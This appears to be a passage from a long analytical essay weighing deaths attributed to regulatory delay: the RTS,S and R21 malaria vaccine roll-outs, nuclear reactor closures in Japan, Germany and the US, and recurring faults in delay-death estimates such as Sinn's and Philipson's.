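The best argument for the pilots is that without them nobody would have noticed if the vaccine had been harming girls, as was feared, just as doctors had not noticed that the heart drugs tested in CAST were killing patients. If WHO had recommended RTS,S at once and the feared harm had been real, it could have continued for years across much of Africa. The chance to avoid this gave the pilots their value of information, which is the gain expected from learning more before deciding.

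Researchers could have gathered this information without the loss of many lives. When there is too little vaccine for everyone, some children have to wait anyway, and choosing the first areas at random provides a comparison group while making few additional children wait. The pilots gave about 1.8 million doses in their first two years, well below the 12 million that the later rate of supply would have provided. Larger pilots could have protected more children and perhaps answered the safety questions sooner. The 39 months of preparation are much harder to defend, because children went without the vaccine and little of what researchers learned in that time required withholding it.

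Parents were not told that their children were part of a study. *WHO's malaria vaccine study represents a "serious breach of international ethical standards"* (Doshi, February 2020) reported that WHO called the programme a "pilot introduction" and relied on "implied consent", meaning that health workers assumed parents agreed if they brought a child to be vaccinated after local publicity. Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, said that "implied consent is no consent at all". Another bioethicist, Jonathan Kimmelman, pointed out that the programme was listed in a public registry of clinical trials, which amounted to declaring it research.

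WHO's training material mentioned meningitis and cerebral malaria but not the deaths among girls. WHO told Doshi that there was too little evidence to call the deaths even a potential risk. This explanation is difficult to accept, since one of the main purposes of the pilots was to compare deaths between girls and boys. The criticism still applies despite the reassuring results, because nobody knew them when parents were deciding.

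Others objected to the restrictions on who could have the vaccine. Works in Progress describes parents travelling from neighbouring districts to get a dose, and health workers who found it painful to turn away children who were slightly too old. Aaby and Christine Benn, who shared his concern about girls, instead asked in the *BMJ* whether two years of data could settle the safety questions.

### R21 and the roll-out to 2026

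A second vaccine, R21, targets the same protein on the parasite but contains a different ingredient to strengthen the immune response. Ghana and Nigeria licensed it before WHO recommended it in 2023. WHO then expected distribution to begin by mid-2024, which angered Adrian Hill, the head of the Oxford institute that developed R21. "Why would you allow children to die instead of distributing the vaccine?" he asked, as quoted in Freethink's *Why aren't we moving faster on malaria vaccines?*. WHO said the mid-2024 date was conservative.

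By May 2026, 25 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had added a malaria vaccine to their childhood schedules. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, reported that R21 is cheaper than RTS,S, about as effective and in almost unlimited supply. But it estimated that, under Gavi's plans, vaccines would take another decade to reach all children in countries with malaria, and that most children alive today would never get one. Kate O'Brien, a senior WHO official, told CIDRAP that the urgent task was to overcome a funding shortage.

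## Nuclear reactors closed early or never built

A nuclear reactor saves lives less directly than a vaccine does. It produces electricity that would otherwise have come from something more harmful, so the number of deaths from closing it depends on what people use instead. Often they burn more coal or gas, which pollutes the air. Electricity may also become scarcer or more expensive, and people then heat and cool their homes less. Both changes mostly kill people who are already old or ill, so the victims are as hard to identify as those of a delayed heart drug.

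### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by the deaths they cause per terawatt-hour, which is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The figures cover deaths from air pollution and accidents, including accidents in mining and transport.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
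|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

(One dam failure in China in 1975, which killed about 171,000 people, accounts for nearly all the hydropower deaths.)

The nuclear figure is based on 433 deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and 2,314 from Fukushima, where most were caused by the evacuation. Some estimates put Chernobyl's eventual deaths at many thousands, on the assumption that even very small doses of radiation cause some cancers. Using those estimates would make little difference to the ranking, because the world's reactors produced almost 97,000 terawatt-hours between 1965 and 2021. Accidents would have had to kill about 270,000 people for nuclear power to be as deadly as gas, and 2.4 million for it to be as deadly as coal.

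The fossil-fuel figures are less reliable. They come from a 2007 paper in *The Lancet* about European power stations, which have stricter pollution controls than most. Multiplying them by the world's output in 2021 gives 280,000 deaths, whereas newer research on air pollution implies 1.1 to 2.55 million. The true world averages could therefore be four to nine times higher. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still uses the 2007 paper.

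### Japan after 2011

Nuclear power supplied about 30 per cent of Japan's electricity before March 2011, when a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped. Power companies restarted old coal, gas and oil plants, and the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62 to 88 per cent. Most of the fuel was imported and expensive.

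Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, looked for deaths caused by the resulting rise in electricity prices. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household prices rose 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, but only 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had none. Regulators approved the increases at different times in different regions, so the economists could compare cities whose prices had just jumped with cities whose prices had not. They used monthly records from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014.

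First, they found that a 10 per cent rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3 per cent two months later, once people had seen their bills. Second, they found that each extra hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028 per cent compared with an hour of mild weather. Third, they found that cold was more dangerous when electricity was more expensive. A 10 per cent price rise added about 0.01 percentage points to the effect of each freezing hour, mainly through deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Prices made no clear difference in mild or hot weather.

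From these results they calculated that freezing weather killed 1,683 people a year in the 21 cities, and that 320 of them would have lived if prices had not gone up.

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity prices, 21 cities, 2011–14 | 1,280 |
| Higher electricity prices, extrapolated to all of Japan | over 4,500 |
| Evacuation around Fukushima, to March 2015 | 1,232 |
| Radiation from Fukushima, projected total | 130 |

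*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the study, said in its abstract that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident. The published version has a milder title and omits that sentence from the abstract, but makes much the same comparison in the text. The comparison depends on the extrapolation, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from the evacuation and radiation together.

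The shutdown probably caused less of the price rise than the estimate implies. Oil was expensive in those years, and prices rose by 14 per cent even in Okinawa, which had no reactors. If the other regions would have had a similar increase anyway, between a third and a half of the rise in Tokyo, Kansai and Hokkaido was not due to the shutdown, and the national figure falls to roughly 2,300 to 2,800.

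Comparing these deaths with those from the accident is also the wrong way to judge the government's decision, because the closures could only prevent future accidents. On the published figures, the reactors, if left running, would have had to have two or three more accidents like Fukushima within four years to kill 4,500 people. That was very unlikely, though in 2011 there was a good case for stopping the most exposed reactors until engineers had checked them.

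The study also leaves out deaths that the shutdown could have caused through pollution from the extra coal, oil and gas, and through the government's campaign to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) linked that campaign to nearly 7,710 deaths a year, mostly in hot weather.

The government set regional targets for cutting summer electricity use by up to 15 per cent, depending on how short of power each region was. It told households to use fans where they could, or set their air conditioning at 28°C. Compliance was voluntary but widespread. In the first summer after the accident, people in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas raised their average setting from 24.1°C to 26.4°C. Research by He and Tanaka found that extreme temperatures killed more people where the targets were higher. They think price rises explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use, which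 may be why the study of prices found no extra deaths from heat.

The two estimates overlap, so they should not be added together. The number of summer deaths to attribute to the missing reactors is also debatable, since a government facing the same shortage could have told old people to keep their air conditioning on.

### Germany, where coal filled the gap

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records to train a machine-learning model to predict how much each power station would produce under given conditions. For 2011 to 2017, they compared the model's predictions given the actual closures with its predictions if the closed reactors had kept operating.

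Closing the reactors reduced nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard-coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more and gas plants 8.3 more, while net imports rose by 10.2. Using each plant's emissions and existing estimates of their harm, the economists calculated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, or about 21 for every terawatt-hour of nuclear power lost. That is not far below the European death rate for coal.

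The economists also estimated the extra deaths using readings from pollution monitors near the power stations. This gave a lower cost of $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 deaths valued at $7.9 million each. But the estimate covered only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5 per cent of the population, and pollution from tall chimneys travels much further. The economists preferred the higher estimate.

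The 2022 published version appears to have lowered the estimate of the overall cost. The working paper put it at about $12 billion a year, with deaths accounting for more than 70 per cent. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites the published range as three to eight billion euros. If deaths still make up about 70 per cent of the total and each is given the same monetary value as before, that range corresponds to very roughly 300 to 800 deaths a year.

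Germany might have built less wind and solar power without the phase-out. After deciding to close the reactors, the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 per cent, a difference of about 30 terawatt-hours a year. If the closures caused that extra construction, it offset part of the harm by the end of the period. The working paper tests this possibility, but its main estimate assumes that renewables would have grown at the same rate anyway.

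Deaths are much lower where gas, rather than coal, replaces nuclear power. A large nuclear plant closed in California in 2012, and the state replaced its output mainly with gas. In the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s, coal replaced nuclear power, and particle pollution rose. Freese, Chossiere and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Power Generation Phase-Outs Redistribute US Air Quality and Climate-Related Mortality Risk*, simulated closing every American reactor at once. Fossil-fuel plants would have to generate more electricity, and HealthDay reports that the extra pollution would kill 5,200 people in one year.

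### Reactors nobody built

When a reactor closes, researchers can see which other power stations ran more, but for reactors that were never built they have to guess what a country would have done over several decades.

The best-known figure in this debate is an estimate of the deaths that existing reactors prevented. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen considered what would have happened if the world had burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power from 1971 to 2009. They assumed that coal would have replaced any reactor that ran at more than 65 per cent of its capacity and gas would have replaced the rest, so about 95 per cent of the replacement electricity would have come from coal. They multiplied the lost electricity by death rates from the same *Lancet* paper, and estimated that nuclear power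 prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused 4,900.

The death rates could be about four times too high or too low, so the total could be anywhere from about half a million to seven million. The total depends even more on which fuel would have replaced nuclear power. If gas had replaced every reactor, it would be only about 180,000. Kharecha and Hansen assume coal because coal plants resemble nuclear ones in size, cost and running hours. That is reasonable for the 1970s, when utilities were choosing between the two. But Japan replaced most of its lost nuclear power with gas and oil, and even in Germany hard coal made up only a little over half of the replacement. A range of several hundred thousand to two million seems more defensible than 1.84 million on its own.

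Makarin and colleagues studied 34 countries that have had nuclear power to estimate how many years of life were lost because reactors were never built. Before Chernobyl, the democracies among them were adding reactors quickly, but afterwards growth fell sharply and eventually stopped. The researchers extended the earlier trend to the present and concluded that 389 more plants would have been built without the accident, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. Using satellite measurements of pollution and an existing estimate of how pollution shortens life, they put the loss at 318 million life-years. They caution that this number "should not be interpreted literally".

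The estimate is almost certainly too high, since it implies that more than 800,000 life-years were lost for each missing plant. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so one that replaced coal for all 38 years since Chernobyl would have prevented about 7,500 deaths at the European rate. If each death loses ten years of life, that is 75,000 life-years, less than a tenth of the implied figure. Even the highest of the newer estimates for coal raises this only to about 680,000. Many of the missing plants would also have saved fewer life-years than this because they would have opened late in the period or replaced gas.

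### Did regulators stop the reactors?

Even if the missing reactors are counted correctly, the resulting deaths can be attributed to regulation only if regulators were the reason the reactors closed early or were never built. Several other things went wrong for nuclear power at about the same time.

American utilities placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and eight years before Chernobyl. They had planned for electricity demand to keep growing at about 7 per cent a year, but it grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and they cancelled dozens of reactors they no longer needed. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016), a review of earlier statistical work, cites a finding that economic development makes countries more likely to build reactors, which also suggests that demand matters.

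The study by Makarin and colleagues counts reactors when they start operating, which is a problem because reactors take so long to build. Most of those that opened in the mid-1980s had been ordered in the early 1970s. If utilities had responded to Chernobyl only by ordering fewer reactors, openings would not have declined until years later. An immediate drop must come mostly from reactors that companies abandoned during construction or had not ordered years earlier. Chernobyl may explain some of the abandoned reactors, but it cannot explain a lack of orders before the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise treats the accident as only one of several causes.

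High interest rates were another cause, and they made regulatory delay much more expensive. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a reactor in equal yearly instalments, all of it borrowed.

| Construction time | Cost on completion at 4% interest | Cost on completion at 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.11 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 12 years | $1.25 billion | $2.01 billion |

Six extra years add about $150 million at the low interest rate but about $660 million at the high one. If a regulator caused the delay and the central bank raised the interest rate, there is no single correct way to divide the extra cost between them.

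Regulators caused some of the delays. Makarin and colleagues cite studies in which officials introduced new requirements during construction, forcing builders to redo finished work. They also cite an estimate that regulation costs an average American nuclear plant about $60 million a year. For a plant producing 8 terawatt-hours a year, that is three-quarters of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which is enough to hurt a struggling plant but not enough to explain why companies stopped building. Regulation probably adds more to the cost of construction, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

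Two reactors in Georgia show how hard it is to work out how much regulation adds to the cost of nuclear power. Their expected cost rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction, and later went well beyond that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had approved the design and issued the licences before most of the overruns occurred, so slow licensing cannot have been the main reason. Inexperienced builders and a supplier's bankruptcy caused much of the increase. China has recently built reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each, but it has cheaper labour, repeats the same designs and gives the public less opportunity to object.

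Some evidence suggests that political opposition raised costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that American states with more environmentalist politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. High interest rates and weak demand affected coal too, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, members of Congress who had received more money from fossil-fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions also began to speak against it more. Neither result shows how many reactors were lost as a consequence.

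Cheap gas became important later. Gas plants take about two years to build, and from around 2010 American shale gas made electricity so cheap that some existing reactors lost money. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019, although the NRC had licensed it to run until 2034.

### Accidents, weapons and renewables

Opponents of nuclear power have a stronger case than the table of death rates suggests, because the table covers only past deaths. Only two accidents at nuclear power stations have released large amounts of radiation, too few to estimate the risk of a much worse one. The social damage can also be enormous even when deaths are limited. More than 500,000 people worked on the emergency response and clean-up at Chernobyl, and in 1991 Belarus spent 22 per cent of its national budget on the consequences. Spent fuel will need secure storage for many thousands of years,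 although so far it has killed very few people.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, warns against considering these risks alone. It points out that fine-particle pollution kills about seven million people a year and receives less attention because the harm is so spread out. (Power stations cause only a minority of those deaths.)

Stopping construction did not remove the accident risk. According to Makarin and colleagues, democracies that built fewer new reactors kept their old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and old reactors have more accidents.

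The spread of nuclear weapons is the hardest risk to quantify. The technology that enriches uranium for reactors can also produce material for bombs, but Kharecha and Hansen left this out because they saw no meaningful way to measure it. They estimated that nuclear power prevented 76,000 deaths a year in the 2000s. If nuclear power also added one percentage point to the yearly chance of a war that would kill 7.6 million people, the expected deaths would cancel that benefit. Nobody knows the true increase, but it is probably far smaller, since countries can and do seek bombs without building power stations.

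The other main objection is that countries could have built alternatives to nuclear plants. Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues argued in *Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* (2013) that energy efficiency and renewables reduce emissions more effectively than nuclear power. Kharecha and Hansen answered in *Response to Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* that the sources are not interchangeable, because coal plants run almost continuously and the best substitute is another source that does the same. In 2020, Sovacool and others compared countries' carbon emissions and concluded in favour of renewables. Fell, Gilbert and colleagues disputed their analysis in *Reply to “Differences in carbon emissions reduction between countries pursuing renewable electricity”* (2020).

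Kharecha and Hansen have the better argument about the past. Renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2 per cent of the world's electricity in the 2000s, and wind and solar were still expensive. The objection is much stronger for the future, because solar and wind are as safe as nuclear power and now usually cheaper to build. If a country replaces a planned reactor with enough of them, and with storage for periods of little sun or wind, the delay causes few deaths or none. Kharecha and Hansen partly accept this. They projected that nuclear power could prevent between 420,000 and 7 million deaths from 2010 to 2050, but called these figures upper limits because renewables might replace fossil fuels instead.

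### Restarts and faster licensing

Building a reactor is expensive, but running an existing one costs little. Japan allowed the first of its reactors to restart in August 2015, and 14 were back in operation by the end of 2025. In January 2026 the company that owned Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, while it was still burning a great deal of coal.

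In the United States, the NRC cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan in 2025 to return to operation, three years after a shutdown that was meant to be permanent. The owner of the Three Mile Island reactor also plans to reopen it. That restart needs NRC approval too, but it became worthwhile because Microsoft agreed to buy the power.

American politicians have also adopted the argument about wrongful delay. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress directed the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump complained in an executive order that the agency guarded against remote risks without considering the harm done by its caution. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption, which Kharecha and Hansen had also questioned, that even the smallest dose of radiation is harmful.

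Faster licensing will save few lives soon, because a reactor approved in 2026 is unlikely to produce electricity before the 2030s. It could also cause deaths if it made an accident more likely. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that countries need lasting public confidence to build nuclear plants, and that people associate the major accidents with secrecy and with leaving decisions to too few people. Most of the deaths from the Fukushima accident in Japan came from the evacuation and from the shutdown of other reactors afterwards. A safety rule that prevents a meltdown therefore also prevents such a shutdown, a benefit that estimates of the cost of nuclear regulation usually leave out.

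## What the cases share, and where counts of delay deaths go wrong

Heart drugs, vaccines and nuclear reactors have little in common, but people who count the deaths from delaying them nearly always use some version of the same formula:

Deaths = length of the delay × people eligible each year × share of them who would have been treated × cut in each person's risk of death

Kazman's estimate of 22,000 deaths for streptokinase, for example, assumes a two-year delay, 700,000 patients a year, all of whom would have got the drug, and a cut in their risk of death of 1.6 percentage points. If only half the patients would have got the drug, and the delay is counted from when the FDA's advisers recommended approval, six months before the agency acted, the formula gives about 2,800 deaths with the same medical evidence.

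Because the formula multiplies its four terms, modest errors in each can produce a large error in the total. Overestimating every term by half gives a total about five times the true figure.

The estimated deaths from closing a reactor are the product of the length of the closure, the electricity lost each year, the share of that electricity replaced by fossil fuels, and the deaths per terawatt-hour. The least reliable factor differs from case to case.

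| Case | Weakest term | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 drug amendments | People eligible | Nobody knows which diseases the missing drugs would have treated |
| Timolol | Length of the delay | Critics start the clock in 1967, 1974 or 1981 |
| Gieringer's count for all drugs | Cut in risk | He assumed later drugs were as valuable as those of the 1950s |
| HIV combination therapy | Length of the delay | The FDA took only weeks, so saving a year meant faster research |
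| Early approval of cancer drugs | Length of the delay | Companies might have finished their trials sooner if they could not sell the drugs |
| Faster review under user fees | Cut in risk | Economists inferred the benefit from sales |
| COVID-19 vaccines, three weeks of review | Share treated | There were few doses at first |
| RTS,S | Share treated | Nobody knows how much vaccine GSK would have made after an early order |
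| Closed reactors | Cut in risk | Deaths depend on the replacement fuel and on models of pollution |
| Reactors never built | Electricity lost | Regulation was one of several reasons why companies stopped building |

### Recurring faults

Most counts start with a product now known to have worked, so delay looks more harmful than it could have looked to the regulator at the time. According to Philipson and Sun, the FDA eventually approves only 8 per cent of the drugs for which companies seek permission to start human trials, or about one success for every eleven failures. Releasing drugs sooner would also release some of the failures, and a fair estimate would subtract their harm and expense. Sun and Philipson did not do this for HIV therapy.

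Counting the delay from an earlier date also raises the total. The Daily Signal says that beta-blockers might have saved up to 17,000 lives a year and that as many as 100,000 people died waiting for them, which implies a delay of about six years. An older calculation reached the same total by multiplying 10,000 lives a year by ten years. Because such different inputs give the same round number, there is reason to distrust it. A better starting point is the day the main trial's results appeared, which *Life Years Lost Due to Regulatory and Reimbursement Delays* uses for prostate, breast and lung cancer drugs in England, Scotland and France. That date can be too late if the regulator also held up the trial. Wardell complained that this happened to American research on beta-blockers.

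Critics often blame the regulator for time that companies or scientists took. One study followed new drugs through the regulators of the United States, Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026). The median review took 9 to 14 months, but the median delay before companies applied ranged from zero to 18.5 months. Most of the difference between countries therefore came from when companies chose to apply. Trials take longer than either the review or the delay in applying. In the United States, a typical drug takes 9.3 years to go from its first human trial to a decision on insurance coverage (AJMC, 2026).

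Companies are also responsible for some of the review time. Alan Goldhammer, who worked on the user-fee programme while in the drug industry, commented under Hooper and Henderson's article that most difficult reviews involve a drug whose trials showed only marginal benefit. Blaming the regulator for all this time exaggerates how many of the deaths a faster regulator could have prevented.

Counts also tend to assume that patients had nothing else to take and would have started the new product at once. Both assumptions usually raise the total. Gieringer's blood-pressure drugs, for example, were on sale for years before they helped most of the people who needed them. The oncologist David Stewart, who has counted the life-years lost to slow approval of cancer drugs, told CancerNetwork that other illnesses and inability to pay might limit treatment to a fraction of dying patients, but he thought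 the loss would still be large. Occasionally, assuming there was no substitute lowers the total, because the substitute is itself harmful, as coal plants were in Germany.

A count of deaths treats every death alike, however much life the person had left. On the estimate Mulligan used, Americans who died of COVID-19 lost about four healthy years each, whereas an African child who dies of malaria at age two loses roughly sixty years. So 10,000 deaths from delaying a vaccine represent about 40,000 life-years if the victims are Americans with COVID-19 and 600,000 if they are African two-year-olds with malaria. Counting only deaths therefore understates the harm of delays that kill the young relative to those that kill the old.

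The last common fault is to assume that a drug released without trials would do just as much good. Ramachandran (2025) told a US Senate committee that insurers, guideline writers and doctors all rely on the FDA's evaluation of a new product. Shortening or dropping trials would reduce the delay, but it may also reduce the share of patients who get the right drug. The American heart-attack survivors who went without propranolol until 1981 did so because the evidence for using it was lacking, even though the drug was already available.

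### Harms that nobody sees

Most of these faults exaggerate the harm done by delay, but estimates of the harm that caution prevents are just as incomplete. A company that must prove its drug works may drop a useless or harmful one after an early trial, so it never goes on sale. The people it would have hurt are as hard to identify as those who die waiting for a good drug. Thalidomide is famous in the United States because other countries used it, so Americans could see the harm they had avoided.

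Stewart's comparison shows how easy it is to leave this benefit out. He believes that far more life is lost to slow approval than stricter safety rules save, but he based his estimate of the life saved on deaths from toxic drugs in phase 1 trials, which involve very few people. His figure omits the much larger number who might have taken a dangerous drug if it had gone on sale without further testing, just as Gieringer's list of disasters omits drugs that raise the death rate without anyone noticing.

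Companies drop bad products partly because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations, so regulators do not deserve all the credit. Philipson and Sun cite an estimate that legal costs, at their peak, made up about 90 per cent of the price of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. The value of regulation therefore depends on how many bad drugs lawsuits would have deterred anyway, which nobody has measured well.

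Rare, very large errors such as Vioxx make the problem worse. If one new drug in 300 killed 40,000 people before anyone stopped it, and the FDA approved 30 drugs a year, there would be an average of one disaster a decade, or about 130 deaths for every drug approved. But about 37 per cent of decades would have no disaster, and a researcher who studied one of those would conclude that extra caution was worth very little. About one decade in four would have two or more disasters, and the same method would then make extra caution seem well worth the delay.

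This is why re-estimating the deaths from a single drug could reverse the conclusion about user fees. The benefits of speed are almost as uneven, since three approvals produced two-thirds of the life-years gained from early access to cancer drugs. Opponents and supporters of nuclear power both argue from two large accidents. In all these cases, the average over a few years is a poor guide to the long run.

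### Drugs that nobody developed

The largest loss may come from products that never exist. If a drug would save 1,000 people a year, delaying it by two years leads to about 2,000 deaths, but abandoning it leads to another 1,000 every year until someone develops something as good. However, companies usually drop the drugs they expect least from, and many of those would have failed anyway.

Estimates of how many new drugs are lost to regulation vary widely. Peltzman and Wiggins both put the reduction at about 60 per cent. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) estimated that longer FDA reviews would eventually mean about 2 per cent fewer new drugs, or about one a year. These estimates are compatible because CBO considered slower review of finished applications, whereas the 1962 law demanded a new and expensive kind of proof.

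The best attempt to estimate how much life is lost to missing drugs concerns cancer. *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) opens with a passage about lung cancer drugs, quoted on the economics website Econlib. In the previous five years the FDA had approved eight such drugs, all for patients with the most advanced form of the disease. One of the best known, Avastin, extended these patients' survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. No company had ever won approval for a drug to prevent lung cancer.

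Patents help to explain this. A patent lasts 20 years, and a company normally files for it before trials begin. A trial that counts deaths can finish quickly when patients are close to death, but it may take decades in healthy people. A company has 15 years of sales without competition if its trials take 5 years, but only 2 if they take 18. Companies therefore invest more in drugs with short trials, as Williams explained to Medical Xpress (2015), even when drugs with long trials would do more good.

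Budish and colleagues used blood cancers such as leukaemia as a comparison. Researchers can use surrogate endpoints for these diseases, so a trial can be short even when patients live for years. The economists found that shorter trials had attracted more research to blood cancers and that this research had improved patients' health. They estimated that if drugs for other cancers could have reached the market as quickly, Americans diagnosed with those cancers in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 life-years. That is nearly twelve times what Medicare patients gained from nine years of accelerated cancer approvals.

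At $100,000 per life-year, the loss is worth $89 billion, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion (70,000 to 1.7 million life-years). Patients diagnosed in each later year lose a similar amount, so the economists divided $89 billion by 0.04 (a 5 per cent discount rate minus 1 per cent population growth) to get a total of $2.2 trillion. They call the estimate "rough at best".

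The interval covers only statistical error. The calculation assumes that extra research on lung or breast cancer would have succeeded as it did for leukaemia, though solid tumours may be harder to treat. It also assumes that reliable surrogate endpoints exist for other cancers. Budish and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an unreliable surrogate could attract more research without lengthening anyone's life. In heart disease, it took large studies to show that blood pressure was a good surrogate and irregular heartbeats a disastrous one.

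In his Econlib article, David Henderson blames the FDA, because it decides which endpoints to accept. One reader objected that somebody has to pay for the research showing that an endpoint is reliable, and the FDA has no budget for it. Another noted that 74 per cent of the cancer drugs approved in the previous decade had already relied on surrogate endpoints. The first reader has the better argument. Besides surrogate endpoints, Budish and colleagues suggest public funding and changes to patents, neither of which the FDA controls. So the 890,000 life-years are a reasonable guess at the loss from slow trials combined with fixed patents, but regulation is responsible for only part of it.

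### A claim of 102 million deaths

Some recent totals are far larger. Sinn's *Ubiquitous Pragmatic Trial Impact Analysis* proposes that patients should be able to take a drug once it has passed its first small safety trials, while doctors collect data on whether it works. The proposal relies on a companion paper's estimate that 102 million people (range 37 million to 214 million) died between 1962 and 2024 waiting for drugs that were later approved.

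The delay in this calculation is 8.2 years, the average time from the end of the first safety trials to approval. To prevent 102 million deaths in that time, the drugs would have to prevent 12.4 million a year worldwide, more than a fifth of the 55 million yearly deaths from disease that Sinn assumes. Multiplying a yearly benefit by the length of a delay is legitimate, and Gieringer did much the same. The problem is counting all 8.2 years as delay.

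These counts of delay deaths treat the time spent on every trial of whether a drug works as delay caused by the law, as though companies would otherwise have run none of those trials. They also assume that doctors would have used each drug as widely and as well before the trials as after them. But a first safety trial, in a few dozen healthy volunteers, does not show whether a drug helps sick people, or which few of the many drugs at that stage will succeed. The counts include the lives those few would have saved but leave out the effects on patients who would have taken the others.

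The total also includes deaths worldwide, although the 1962 law applies to the United States and many of the people who died could not afford drugs that were already on sale. If half of the 8.2 years was necessary and half of the patients would have received the drug in time, the total falls from 102 million to about 25 million, before subtracting any harm from the failures. Nobody knows the right fractions, which is a good reason not to quote the total.

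Sinn adds another 416 million future deaths, calculated as 8.2 years × 150,000 deaths a day × 338. The 338 is 92.6 per cent of the days in a year, because Sinn assumes that medicine will eventually be able to prevent 92.6 per cent of deaths from disease. Elsewhere Sinn considers a figure of 25 per cent and describes it as half the paper's own estimate, though it is just over a quarter. Using 25 per cent reduces the 416 million to 112 million. Sinn also assumes that dropping the requirement to prove efficacy before sale would lead medicine to reach this level the full 8.2 years sooner. But medicine can get there only by finding out which treatments work, so worse evidence might just as easily delay it.

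The paper also puts the harm from delay at 3,070 times the harm that bad drugs would have done. It estimates that delay has taken 7.94 billion years of healthy life, so the ratio implies that regulation has prevented the loss of only about 2.6 million years since 1962. Graham estimated that Vioxx alone caused the loss of between 600,000 and 1 million life-years in the United States. The ratio therefore holds only if regulators have stopped no more than the equivalent of three or four drugs like Vioxx worldwide in 62 years.

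Sinn's suggestion to run large, cheap trials inside ordinary hospitals is better than the arithmetic. Such trials could both shorten the wait and improve the evidence. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested hydroxychloroquine, cost about $500 a patient, compared with a typical $41,000 for a late-stage trial.

### Ten trillion dollars for one year

Tomas Philipson, one of the economists behind the user-fee study, published a much more conventional estimate in June 2026. His *Wall Street Journal* article, *The FDA’s New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* (2026), says that taking one year off the decade it takes to develop and approve a medical product would be worth about $10 trillion, and taking off six years would be worth $49 trillion. *The Trump Administration’s Best Healthcare Idea Isn’t the One Getting Attention* (2026), in the Daily Signal, gives a wider range of $4 trillion to $61 trillion.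 The underlying report, *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*, comes from Unleash Prosperity, a free-market group.

The FDA's whole review now takes only about a year, so the one-year saving that news coverage describes as coming off the "review" would have to come mostly from trials of effectiveness. In Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, Philipson says these trials account for most of the decade. Unleash Prosperity's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026) lists his proposed reforms, which include comparing treated patients with people outside the trial and gathering more of the evidence after a product goes on sale.

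Most of the $10 trillion comes from Philipson's assumption that medical products are worth about 15 times their price. He illustrates the idea with someone who would pay $100 a year to be able to brush their teeth and buys a toothbrush for $5, so the toothbrush is worth 20 times its price. If the multiple for medical products were 5, the total would be roughly $3 trillion.

Philipson's own earlier work points to a much lower number. He and his colleagues estimated that user fees, which saved about five months per drug, were worth $18 billion to $31 billion. At the same rate, a full year would be worth $43 billion to $74 billion, and the new figure is at least 130 times that. The new figure also covers medical devices and the effect of faster approval on innovation, but it is hard to believe these explain most of the difference. In the earlier study, patients gained at most twice as much as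 companies.

Cancer drugs provide another check on the multiple of 15. The life-years that Medicare patients gained from accelerated approval, valued at $100,000 each, were worth $7.6 billion, or about 0.4 times the extra spending. The true multiple is higher, because this leaves out better quality of life and the years after a patent expires, when the drug becomes cheap. Some products, such as HIV therapy and childhood vaccines, may well exceed 15. But the average depends on the mix of products like those and cancer drugs that never lengthened anyone's life, and shorter trials would make it harder to tell them apart.

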